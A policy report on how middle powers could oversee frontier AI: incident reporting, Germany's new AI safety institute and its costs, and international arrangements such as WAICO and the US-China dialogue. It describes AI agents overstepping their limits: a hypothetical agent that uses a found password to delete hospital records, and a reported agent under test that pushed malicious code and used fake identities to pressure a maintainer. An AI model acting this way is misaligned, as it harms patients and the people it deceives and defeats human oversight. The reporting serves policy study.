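Suppose a court uses an AI agent, built on an American company's newest model, to sort its case files. The agent finds a stored password, uses it to get into a public hospital's network and deletes medication records. A patient receives the wrong dose and dies.

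The first step works well in Brazil, where a 2025 resolution on AI in the judiciary gives the court 72 hours to report the event to another part of the state, which can require corrective action. The court would probably have to stop using the agent. This is one of only three rules in the mapping with both a deadline and a consequence.

The hospital isn't a court, so the resolution doesn't cover it. The ANPD might ask how the hospital and the court protected patients' data, and the police or the family's lawyers might pursue whoever was negligent. The court's responsibility for the model doesn't extend to the developer, which has no duty to report what happened. No Brazilian authority has a specific right to demand the model and find out whether it would do the same thing elsewhere. Other hospitals may learn of the danger from the newspapers.

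In the Netherlands, the EU's rules apply from that point. The American company must report the incident to the AI Office without undue delay. The Office can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it across the EU. It can also fine the company for hiding the incident.

But the duty falls on the developer, which is thousands of kilometres away and may not know what its model did inside a Dutch hospital. Somebody in the Netherlands has to work out that an AI agent deleted the records and tell the company or the Office, which won't happen if the hospital's technicians blame a faulty update. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI might give the court more responsibility for identifying and reporting such incidents, but their main duties don't apply until December 2027.

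Both systems also lack a body whose job is to put together reports from different organisations. Every reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one organisation to report on what it controls. If agents from three companies each deleted records in a different country, the cases might look like isolated mistakes.

Even without testing models, a small government could keep its own database of serious incidents, sort them by the categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share them with the AI Office, which has the power to act. Schwab and colleagues take this suggestion from Iradukunda, who also warns that the richer side tends to set the agenda in such partnerships. For Kenya, which has already promised a reporting channel, this would be a fairly cheap way to get its incidents taken into account.

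### Is severe risk the right priority?

Many of these governments would say they have more urgent concerns. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that much AI policy in their sample is about getting a fair share of the benefits, through computing power, skills, local industry and models that work in local languages. They think this is the more pressing half of the question for many governments, but that is an informed judgement without figures, because they mapped only the other half.

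A minister in Nairobi or Abuja might reasonably agree. A chatbot that is poor at Swahili or Hausa fails people every day, while a catastrophe is uncertain and its causes lie mostly in California or China. Kenya can train engineers and buy computing time, but it can't do much about how OpenAI trains its next model. Anton Leicht, whose essays the paper discusses, makes this case more generally. He argues that countries without a frontier developer will suffer the disruption from AI but capture few of the gains, and that their laws were never likely to restrain the leading companies. He thinks they should concentrate on how people use AI at home. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments already do, because nearly all their rules are about use.

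The argument is convincing about where a small country has influence, but less so about how much it has to lose. As Australia found out, an agent can break into a country's health system whether or not that country has its own language model, and Australia had the officials and the money to investigate. Malonza, another writer cited in the paper, observes that the places least able to detect AI failures would also find it hardest to cope with one.

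The strict bills in Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil suggest that poorer countries are not indifferent to severe risks. Several richer countries with bigger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. However, strict rules are easier to draft when a country has no AI companies to upset and doesn't yet have to pay for enforcement. Brazil's bill also shows that a government can address severe risks alongside other concerns, because it would require developers to assess systemic risks and to pay Brazilian writers and artists whose work they use.

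## Should a country build its own institute?

Until this summer Germany relied on the EU's AI Office and its own cybersecurity agency. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 that this wasn't enough, and the German institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. It would bring the number of working institutes to nine if borrowed staff count as committed staff.

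Germany's AI safety institute is for now a "virtual" body, with all of its known staff borrowed from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which handles cybersecurity, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. On 27 October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

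### How broad should the mandate be?

Germany's digital ministry has promised to widen the institute's subjects in a second phase, beyond the council's original focus on cybersecurity, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a report for the Institute for Law & AI (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities AI brings and pass security findings to businesses and civil society.

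Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants a narrower institute. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) proposes limiting the work to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and leaving employment, consumer protection, privacy and ethics to other bodies. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want the institute to cover privacy and ethics as well as AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing.

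The choice affects access to unreleased models as well as workload. Pralle and colleagues argue that a developer deciding whether to share such a model needs to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may gradually become a regulator. They would still let the institute examine more than general-purpose models. A model trained on genomes, for example, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

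Germany's split of AI oversight between two agencies leaves a gap. The BSI covers "security", meaning attacks and misuse, while the Bundesnetzagentur covers "safety". dpa-AFX's examples of safety failures are a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour. An agent that breaks out of a test on its own is neither an attack by an outsider nor an ordinary product fault. Unless one agency takes clear responsibility for such cases, Germany could neglect the problem that caused the most alarm in 2026.

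A narrow start seems wiser. The institute can add subjects once it has the staff, but developers that come to see it as a regulator may not change their minds.

### Who hears about a dangerous model?

On 29 July the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had become Germany's market surveillance authority for the EU AI Act. One of the two agencies at the institute's core is therefore a regulator, and the other, the BSI, has enforcement powers of its own. Pralle and colleagues warn that if a developer shared a model with the institute in confidence, the Bundesnetzagentur might use the results to ask the European Commission to act. They suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer.

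Wählisch worries that a German institute will find serious dangers and nobody will act on them. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, when the institute must involve the AI Office, and when it must tell the public. He also points out that companies can cite government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found.

These two proposals conflict. If the institute discovers that an unreleased model can take over a hospital's network but shares only general findings, the regulators learn that such models exist but not which company is about to release one. A written threshold might be a reasonable compromise. Routine results would stay confidential, results above a defined level of danger would go to the AI Office, and developers would know this before they handed anything over. Some developers would share less, but the AI Office can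 already demand their safety evidence, so they would be giving up less than it first appears.

The institute is asking developers to trust it because it doesn't regulate them. Claudia Plattner, who is the BSI's president and runs half of the institute, called in October for regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments and for a body to check that companies comply, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She may well be right, but her call makes the institute's position more awkward.

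### Pay, legal form and location

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants "world-class experts", but German public-sector pay makes them hard to hire. German law generally bars federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's finding that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023.

They suggest a GmbH, a limited company, wholly owned by the federal government and modelled on SPRIND, a state-owned company that funds high-risk innovation. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself when there are compelling reasons to pay staff above the federal scale. SPRIND can also carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years, which would help an institute whose priorities might change in a few months. Bitkom wants the same legal form, and so does KIRA, a German centre for AI risks,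 in the lobby-register entry *AI Security Institute*.

Registering the institute as a GmbH wouldn't achieve this alone, because the flexibility comes from the special law. Without such a law, the institute would still pay civil-service salaries.

The company form would also do little for the institute's independence, since the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch points to the American institute, whose purpose changed with the administration. He recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

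The institute's location has attracted a lot of attention, though it is a fairly minor question. Saarland offered to cover the rent for a time if the institute came to Saarbrücken, which has a strong cluster of AI and security research. Munich, Dresden, Darmstadt and Bonn also had supporters. Berlin won the first phase because it is close to the ministries, and the location for the second phase is undecided. Pralle and colleagues favour staying in Berlin, since the institute will often have to brief ministers at short notice and may handle classified material. Splitting a small team between two cities would lose some of the benefit of being near the ministries.

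### What would Germany gain?

When Anthropic announced Mythos, the German government at first had no access to it, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. Ministers had to rely on what the company and foreign testers chose to publish to judge whether it might threaten German networks.

They also have less time to find out for themselves. German interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said in ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI* that organisations had an average of 61 days in 2024 to fix a known software flaw before attackers exploited it, but only eight by the second quarter of 2026. Nobody can recruit a test team in eight days, but an existing team can at least repeat a partner's test on software that German companies use.

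The EU's AI Office doesn't fully meet this need. Under the AI Act, systemic risk concerns the EU market as a whole, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. If a model is especially good at attacking a system used only by German ministries, the Office may not treat it as a priority.

An institute can also bring its own results to joint tests. Germany's institute was in contact with its British and French counterparts by early August. However, the BSI had attended an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul before the council's decision. Partners value competent testers, who could work in any agency.

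Wählisch suggests that the institute could also advise German authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes. For instance, a financial supervisor reading a developer's safety report may not notice that the tests were too easy.

The last benefit is testing in local languages and conditions. Safeguards that stop a dangerous request in English might fail in another language, and a model might give bad advice about a country's laws or health system. Testers can check for both problems after release without the developer's help. This argument is much stronger for Kenya than for Germany, because developers have commercial reasons to make their products work well in German.

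### What could go wrong?

The most serious objection is that developers may not give a new institute access to their models. By late October the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had run no tests of its own, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. That was more than six months after Anthropic announced the model. Bitkom argues that developers share models with the British institute because its expertise is useful to them, so an excellent German institute would get access too. This is plausible, but it could take years, and the British institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its expertise.

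Good staff are also scarce. Bitkom itself wants the government to release the institute's money in stages, as the institute hires leading experts. If Germany does hire them, some will probably come from other allied institutes, and those hires would not increase the total number of testers working for allied governments.

Critics also fear duplication. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, who helped write a rival German concept, warns against simply building "another centre". Germany's aerospace centre (DLR) already has a research institute with nearly the same name, but DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* describes work on applications in areas such as transport, energy and aerospace, which overlaps less with frontier testing than the name suggests. The AI Office overlaps more, since it evaluates the same models a national institute would.

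Testing can also do harm. Wählisch writes that in July 2026 an agent that UK AISI was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. Staff had deliberately given it internet access and weren't actively monitoring it. The institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. If this can happen at the most experienced institute, a new one needs to pay for containment and constant monitoring from its first test.

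### What would a small institute cost?

Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, roughly what Britain spends. A smaller institute would be much cheaper.

German officials have published the cost of ordinary posts. A Bundestag paper gives the cost of two extra posts at the Bundesnetzagentur as €362,000 a year including overheads, or €181,000 each. The Bundesrat (2026), parliament's upper house, gives staff costs of €1.511 million for 13 mostly senior posts at the BSI, or about €116,000 each before equipment and overheads.

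The estimate below assumes 40 staff, 25 of whom test models. It also assumes that each tester is paid twice as much as a BSI official, which adds €116,000 to the standard cost of €181,000.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 25 × €297,000 | €7.4 million |
| Management, security and policy staff | 15 × €181,000 | €2.7 million |
| Computing and secure facilities | Assumed | €4.0 million |
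| Outside experts | Assumed | €1.0 million |
| Total | | €15.1 million |

The last two items are guesses. If computing and facilities cost twice as much and testers needed three times a BSI official's pay, the total would be about €22 million.

British spending provides a rough check on the estimate of €15 million. Bitkom gives UK AISI's budget as over €76 million and its staff as over 250, which is about €304,000 per person. At that rate, a team of 40 would cost about €12 million. But the New York Times reported only about 100 employees, which would mean about €760,000 per person and €30 million for a team of 40. The €15 million estimate is therefore nearer the bottom of the plausible range.

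Germany could afford any of these sums. Its digital ministry has a core budget of €1.52 billion for 2027, according to netzpolitik.org's *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, so €15 million would be about 1% of it and Bitkom's €75 million about 5%. It is harder to tell whether the institute will get any of this money, because only three of the ministry's more than 80 budget lines clearly concern AI.

The bigger problem is that 25 testers can't cover much. Divided evenly among Bitkom's four subjects, they would form teams of about six, and a team that small would be badly weakened if a company hired away its two best people. UK AISI needed five months and help from an outside firm to build a single cyber range.

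### Cheaper ways to get the same knowledge

One response is to specialise. Ten testers and five other staff would cost about €3.9 million on the same assumptions, or roughly €6 million with €2 million for facilities and outside help. A team of ten working only on cyberattacks might produce results that its government could trade for larger institutes' findings on biological weapons. The danger is that the country could choose the wrong risk to specialise in.

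A country can also pool existing bodies, as France did. Wählisch explains that the French institute combines four organisations, which cover cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, and that it has no separate legal identity. Germany has begun in a similar way. Pooling is quick and needs little new money, but staff still answer to their home agencies, which may recall them during a cyberattack, when the institute needs them most.

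Several countries could also share a regional institute. Five governments splitting the €15 million would pay €3 million each. They would have to agree on a host, what to test first and who may see secret results. Developers, and perhaps the US government, would have to trust all five governments with an unreleased model. A regional institute would therefore be best suited to testing released models, especially if its members share languages that developers neglect. The EU has gone furthest towards sharing, but its AI Office is a regulator, so it can't offer developers the confidentiality that a purely scientific body could.

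Seconding five testers to an existing institute would be cheaper still, at about €1.5 million a year, and they would learn methods that are hard to pick up from published papers. But the host would decide what they work on and might keep the most sensitive results from them. The home government would also have to offer them an interesting job afterwards, or they would leave for another employer.

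A government can also buy tests from independent evaluators. It needs a few experts to write the contract and spot a weak test. Three experts would cost about €0.9 million a year, and the evaluator's fees would be extra. Buying suits a specific question about a released model, such as whether a hospital assistant is safe in the national language. It doesn't solve the access problem, because a private evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The evaluator may also have a conflict of interest if it earns most of its income from the developers it tests.

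### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Anton Leicht advises middle powers to concentrate on how people and companies use AI because he thinks attempts to constrain frontier developers from outside are now counterproductive. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his essays, he argues that the AI Act, the leading attempt of this kind, has faltered through repeated delays, and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He adds that regulation with effects abroad used to work partly because it attracted little political attention, whereas AI attracts a great deal.

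He is only half right about the AI Act. The delays didn't affect the AI Office's powers over frontier developers. But the Office hasn't yet tried to restrict a model against a developer's wishes, which would be a much better test of his claim.

Schwab and colleagues reply that some dangers must be addressed before deployment. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A country can punish people who use a model to make such images, but its rules on use won't remove the model's ability to make them. They also argue that middle powers can build the practical systems that support international agreements, even if they can't write treaties that bind the leading companies.

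A Chatham House study they cite gives this reply some support. It concludes that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, countries that want a say in that coordination should train their testers before a crisis happens.

Leicht's argument is stronger against laws than against institutes. An institute without legal powers constrains nobody, and a government needs to know what models can do if it wants to govern their use well. A bank supervisor, for example, can't sensibly decide whether to let AI agents access customers' accounts without knowing how often the agents exceed their instructions.

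Bitkom puts the extra staff for supervising the AI Act in Germany at just over 60. The €15 million for a small institute would pay for about 83 more at the standard €181,000 each, more than doubling the number. People harmed by faulty AI in hiring or healthcare would probably gain more from those supervisors than from another cyber range.

### Which countries should build one?

The case for a full national institute looks strongest in a large, rich country with a capable cybersecurity agency and close ties to Washington and London. Germany fits well, and €15 million a year is a small price for advice that its ministers currently have to get from abroad. The government should probably hire a respected technical director before it settles on a larger budget, because the director's reputation will determine who else applies.

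Smaller rich countries have less reason to copy Britain. Switzerland and the Netherlands could pool the experts they already have and specialise in one subject, and the Dutch can leave enforcement to the EU's AI Office. Taiwan might choose to study cyberattacks, given the threats it faces. For a small country that already shares intelligence with Britain or the United States, seconding staff to the institute there is a sensible first step, since the host has less reason to keep secrets from them.

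Kenya and Nigeria would probably get more from a shared African institute than from building their own. It could test released models in languages such as Swahili and Hausa. These tests would need little cooperation from developers, and the results would also be new to the larger institutes. The UAE could buy tests straight away, as its central bank already wants outside experts to review banks' AI suppliers.

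South Africa has more basic work to do first. A few officials who collect reports of AI accidents and know whom to call at the developers would cost less than one test team, and they would help even if no developer gave South Africa early access to a model.

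## What international arrangements do governments propose?

As of early December 2026, governments are promoting at least seven international arrangements on AI. The oldest links the safety institutes, and the newest is a dialogue between the United States and China. According to their published terms, none gives anyone the right to examine a developer's model or stop its release. A country that joins one mostly gains information, training or a place in the discussion.

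### What the institutes do together

The US institute founded the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and Britain now coordinates its ten members. Members run joint tests, publish guidance and hold meetings. Membership creates no binding duty, so a government that ignored the guidance would face no penalty.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was then called, ran its first joint test as a pilot in November 2024. Members ran a model through two software platforms, Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, recorded what they did, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The network published findings about the process but little about the model's performance.

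If British testers give a model ten attempts at a task and count the best one, and Japanese testers allow only one, the two teams may report very different abilities for the same model. Japan's institute plans to rely on its partners' evaluations, so it needs to know how they got their results.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The same three countries led a third exercise, on AI agents, that July. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. All three exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so their results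 are not a joint judgment on whether any model was safe.

The United States is the only one of the ten members not named as a participant in the second and third exercises. The AI Security Institute's list for the third begins with the word "including", so American staff may have helped without being named. Kenya took part in both exercises, so some Kenyan officials have at least a little experience of testing, even though there is no confirmed Kenyan institute.

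### A new name and an American agenda

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, but sources disagree about exactly when. The UK government said that members confirmed the change when they met in San Diego early that month. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December, which is the best available date. The Australian department has since updated its accounts of the 2025 tests, so they now use the new name for exercises that took place months before the change.

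British officials said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name also suited the Trump administration, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. There is no public evidence that the administration asked the network to do the same.

US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft guide to automated testing is one of the main sources for the network's own guidance. The United States therefore has a lot of influence over the network's written methods, though it was less visible in the joint tests. NIST said in February 2026 that the centre takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests there.

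Members agreed on eight principles of evaluation, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in February as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are ordinary good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe the method so that others can repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and check the transcripts for signs that something went wrong. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

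They left open whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm, and how flexible a standard report template should be. Three other open questions became the subjects of the papers that Singapore, Canada and France published in July.

That month the members completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, such as private firms that test other companies' models. According to the AI Security Institute, it explains how to choose tests, make results comparable, find out the most a model can do, and track and debug an evaluation. A small government that pays outside evaluators to run its tests could write these steps into the contract.

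The British summaries of both texts mention no level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model. Two institutes could follow the guidance, get the same alarming result and give their governments opposite advice. Members plan to work next on best practices for testing agents.

### WAICO has a treaty and 38 signatories

WAICO has a firmer legal basis than the network because governments created it by treaty. China proposed it in 2025 and hosts it. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement defines WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology developing in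 a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

No complete list of the 29 founding signatories has turned up. The ministry and news reports name 13 of them:

- **Africa:** Cameroon and Ethiopia
- **Asia:** China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan
- **Europe:** Belarus, Russia and Serbia
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries, alongside the six from Europe and Latin America. The total is 28, so the twelve probably exclude China. If so, eight African and eight Asian founders remain unidentified.

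Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37, but by November Chinese officials were counting 38 founding members, so one remains unidentified.

None of WAICO's 21 identified members has a working safety institute, and only Brazil and China have even a doubtful claim to one. If WAICO wanted to test frontier models, it would probably have to borrow testers from China.

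### Is the agreement in force?

A government that signs a treaty usually has to ratify or accept it before being bound by it. China was the first to ratify the treaty for the World AI Cooperation Organization, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, made the decision, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal blog post that relays a ministry briefing.

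Russia later accepted the agreement through a decree signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, the broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. It is unconfirmed whether enough countries have ratified the agreement for it to be in force.

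At the WAICO members' first summit, held in Beijing in November, Iran proposed a specialised department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official said some members liked the idea. Iran also called for affordable access to computing power and models, and for action against military uses of AI.

Klerk.ru describes WAICO's tasks as helping countries exchange technology and experience, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. The regional news agency Tatar-inform adds promoting "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI. None of these tasks would let WAICO inspect a model, impose a safety standard or penalise a member. It has so far produced less on safety than the network, which has published methods.

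### What China offers developing countries

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years. He also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with the African Union, the Arab League, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and other regional groups. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he wants 30 countries to use Mazu, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

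The training promise is for 1,000 places a year. If these were split evenly among WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27. For Togo or Laos, that could greatly increase the number of people who understand AI, though the benefit depends on what they learn. A course on using AI in farming, for example, wouldn't teach anyone to measure a model's hacking ability.

These are China's own promises, and it isn't clear which of them WAICO will carry out. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, wrote in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo that she expects the organisation to invest in infrastructure and transfer technology too.

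WAICO is not a UN agency, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Shortly before the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote a newspaper article inviting the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. There is no sign that the Trump administration has accepted.

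### Leaders of 21 countries call for compulsory testing

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. It was the strongest call for testing that any large group of governments made that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, identifies signatories from eight of the countries:

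- Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who heads the list
- Finland's president and prime minister
- Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz
- Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney
- the prime ministers of Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also signed. The other 13 countries are unconfirmed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

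The leaders cited the year's escapes from safety tests and made demands of three groups.

Under the proposals, companies would accept "mandatory testing before a model is launched", in Stanciuc's summary, and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert advice and trusted evaluations.

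The last demand is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "consider establishing a new international body" to set standards, check compliance, and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. One such threshold might be a model's ability to take over a well-defended company network without help. Two OpenAI models did something close to that in UK AISI's Zero Energy test, so this threshold might already have triggered a meeting. Agreeing on the threshold would be difficult because the Zero Energy result came with so many conditions.

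The statement has no legal force, and the word "consider" does not commit anyone to creating the body. Several signatories also asked for more than their own laws require. Canada and Singapore rely on developers' consent, and the EU asks for outside testers only in its voluntary Code of Practice. Australia announced a plan for compulsory safeguards seven weeks after the statement.

The absence of some countries from the list of signatories is a bigger weakness. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and four of the eight working institutes belong to countries that didn't sign. France is a partial exception because the Commission signed and the Commission's rules apply there.

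Britain's absence is harder to explain, because that same week Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the coming British presidency of the G20. He may have objected to the word "mandatory", since he still favoured voluntary testing at the end of November, but that is a guess. No draft, host or budget for the new international body has appeared since the statement.

### The UN's scientists and its forum

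The UN already has two bodies that could prepare for such an organisation. Its Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines, and it released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. According to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), all 193 UN member states established the panel by resolution. The panel gives every government the same review of the evidence, including the many governments that have nobody to write their own.

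Governments are meant to discuss what to do with that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva the following week. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can give orders to a government or a developer.

Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, and co-led the Dialogue's session on safe and trustworthy AI. She compares this moment in AI to 1944, when governments set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and replaced differing national rules with a common framework. Aviation accident rates fell greatly over the following decades.

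AI governance is far less developed than aviation governance. ICAO rests on a treaty and sets standards for its members, while the Dialogue only brings people together. Aviation regulators can also inspect an aircraft before it flies, but most governments can't inspect a frontier model at all. Finlay's hopes for Geneva were more modest. She wanted participants to commit to a shared scientific process and to link the panel with the network of institutes. Linking them is a good idea because the panel has authority with all UN members and the network has people who run tests.

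The first Dialogue's practical results are hard to identify. During the meeting, the Partnership on AI announced a website where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI responsible, and an annual report that will assess those records. The site will open to the public in spring 2027. It may show which promises companies and governments have kept, but much of the information will be self-reported.

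Ramos points out that many international texts already exist. In 2021, 194 countries, including China, adopted a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI that she had helped to prepare. Agreement among nearly all countries has never been enough to make a company hand over a model, and Ramos argues that governments have still failed to build effective rules and institutions.

### Pax Silica is about chips

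The United States leads Pax Silica, a 2025 alliance that aims to keep the supply of AI technology and chips from depending on China. The Netherlands joined in the summer of 2026. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma announced this on 23 July, though the page is dated June. He signed the membership declaration in Washington beside Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs.

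As a member of the alliance, the Netherlands can cooperate with other members along the whole supply chain, from raw materials to finished products. The Dutch government hopes this will make the country more resilient and protect its leading position in the chip industry. The Netherlands also contributes a lot to the alliance, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. We found no full list of members.

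The Dutch announcement is about economic security and doesn't mention testing models or reporting accidents. A secure supply of chips could help a safety institute that needs computing power, but it also helps developers build stronger models. Dutch ministers apparently see no conflict between joining Pax Silica and supporting compulsory testing, since they did both within a few months.

Much less is public about the AI Opportunity Statement, another American initiative. Ramos mentions it alongside Pax Silica and dates it to 2026. She also cites a Reuters report that the State Department was preparing to press partners in these initiatives to choose a side in the AI competition. Neither the statement's text nor a list of its signatories could be found, so it is unclear what it offers them or whether it covers safety.

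### Washington and Beijing start talking

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

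In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said they would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen.

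Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

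This seems to be the main result of the exchange due by November. No joint text has turned up, nor has any confirmation that the Dialogue held a formal session or that the incident channel is working. The military understanding is also open to wide interpretation. For example, a government that launches a drone that selects its own target might consider this a minor action, even if the government it hits considers it a major one.

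The incident channel looks more useful. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might mistake this for a state attack and respond in kind. Through the channel, American officials could explain what had happened, and Chinese officials could ask for help stopping the agent. The channel would require less trust than a joint slowdown in AI development.

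But the US government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident, and no federal law requires developers to report one promptly. California's law sends reports to the state's emergency services office, which would still have to pass them on to whoever speaks to Beijing. The channel would work much better if federal law required prompt reporting.

The exchange on testing is difficult for a different reason. Chinese officials test mainly for prohibited content, while US CAISI tests mainly for dangerous abilities. Chinese research groups such as Concordia AI might have more to discuss with American testers than the Chinese regulator would.

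### Which arrangements do more than talk?

The table describes work that the arrangements had done or started by early December 2026. "Planned" means that a sponsor has promised work, but there is no public evidence that it has begun.

| Arrangement | Tests models | Sets rules | Shares technology | Only talk so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Yes, in three joint exercises | Voluntary guidance on testing | Testing methods and tools | No |
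| WAICO | No | No | Planned | Mostly, though it has a treaty |
| 21-country statement | No, but calls for testing | No, but calls for standards | No | Yes |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No | Talk, plus a scientific assessment |
| Pax Silica | No | None on model safety | Cooperation on chips and supply chains | Unclear |
| AI Opportunity Statement | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear |
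| US–China dialogue | No, but may exchange methods | A reported understanding on military AI | No | Yes, until the incident channel works |

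## Is there a contest between rival visions of global governance?

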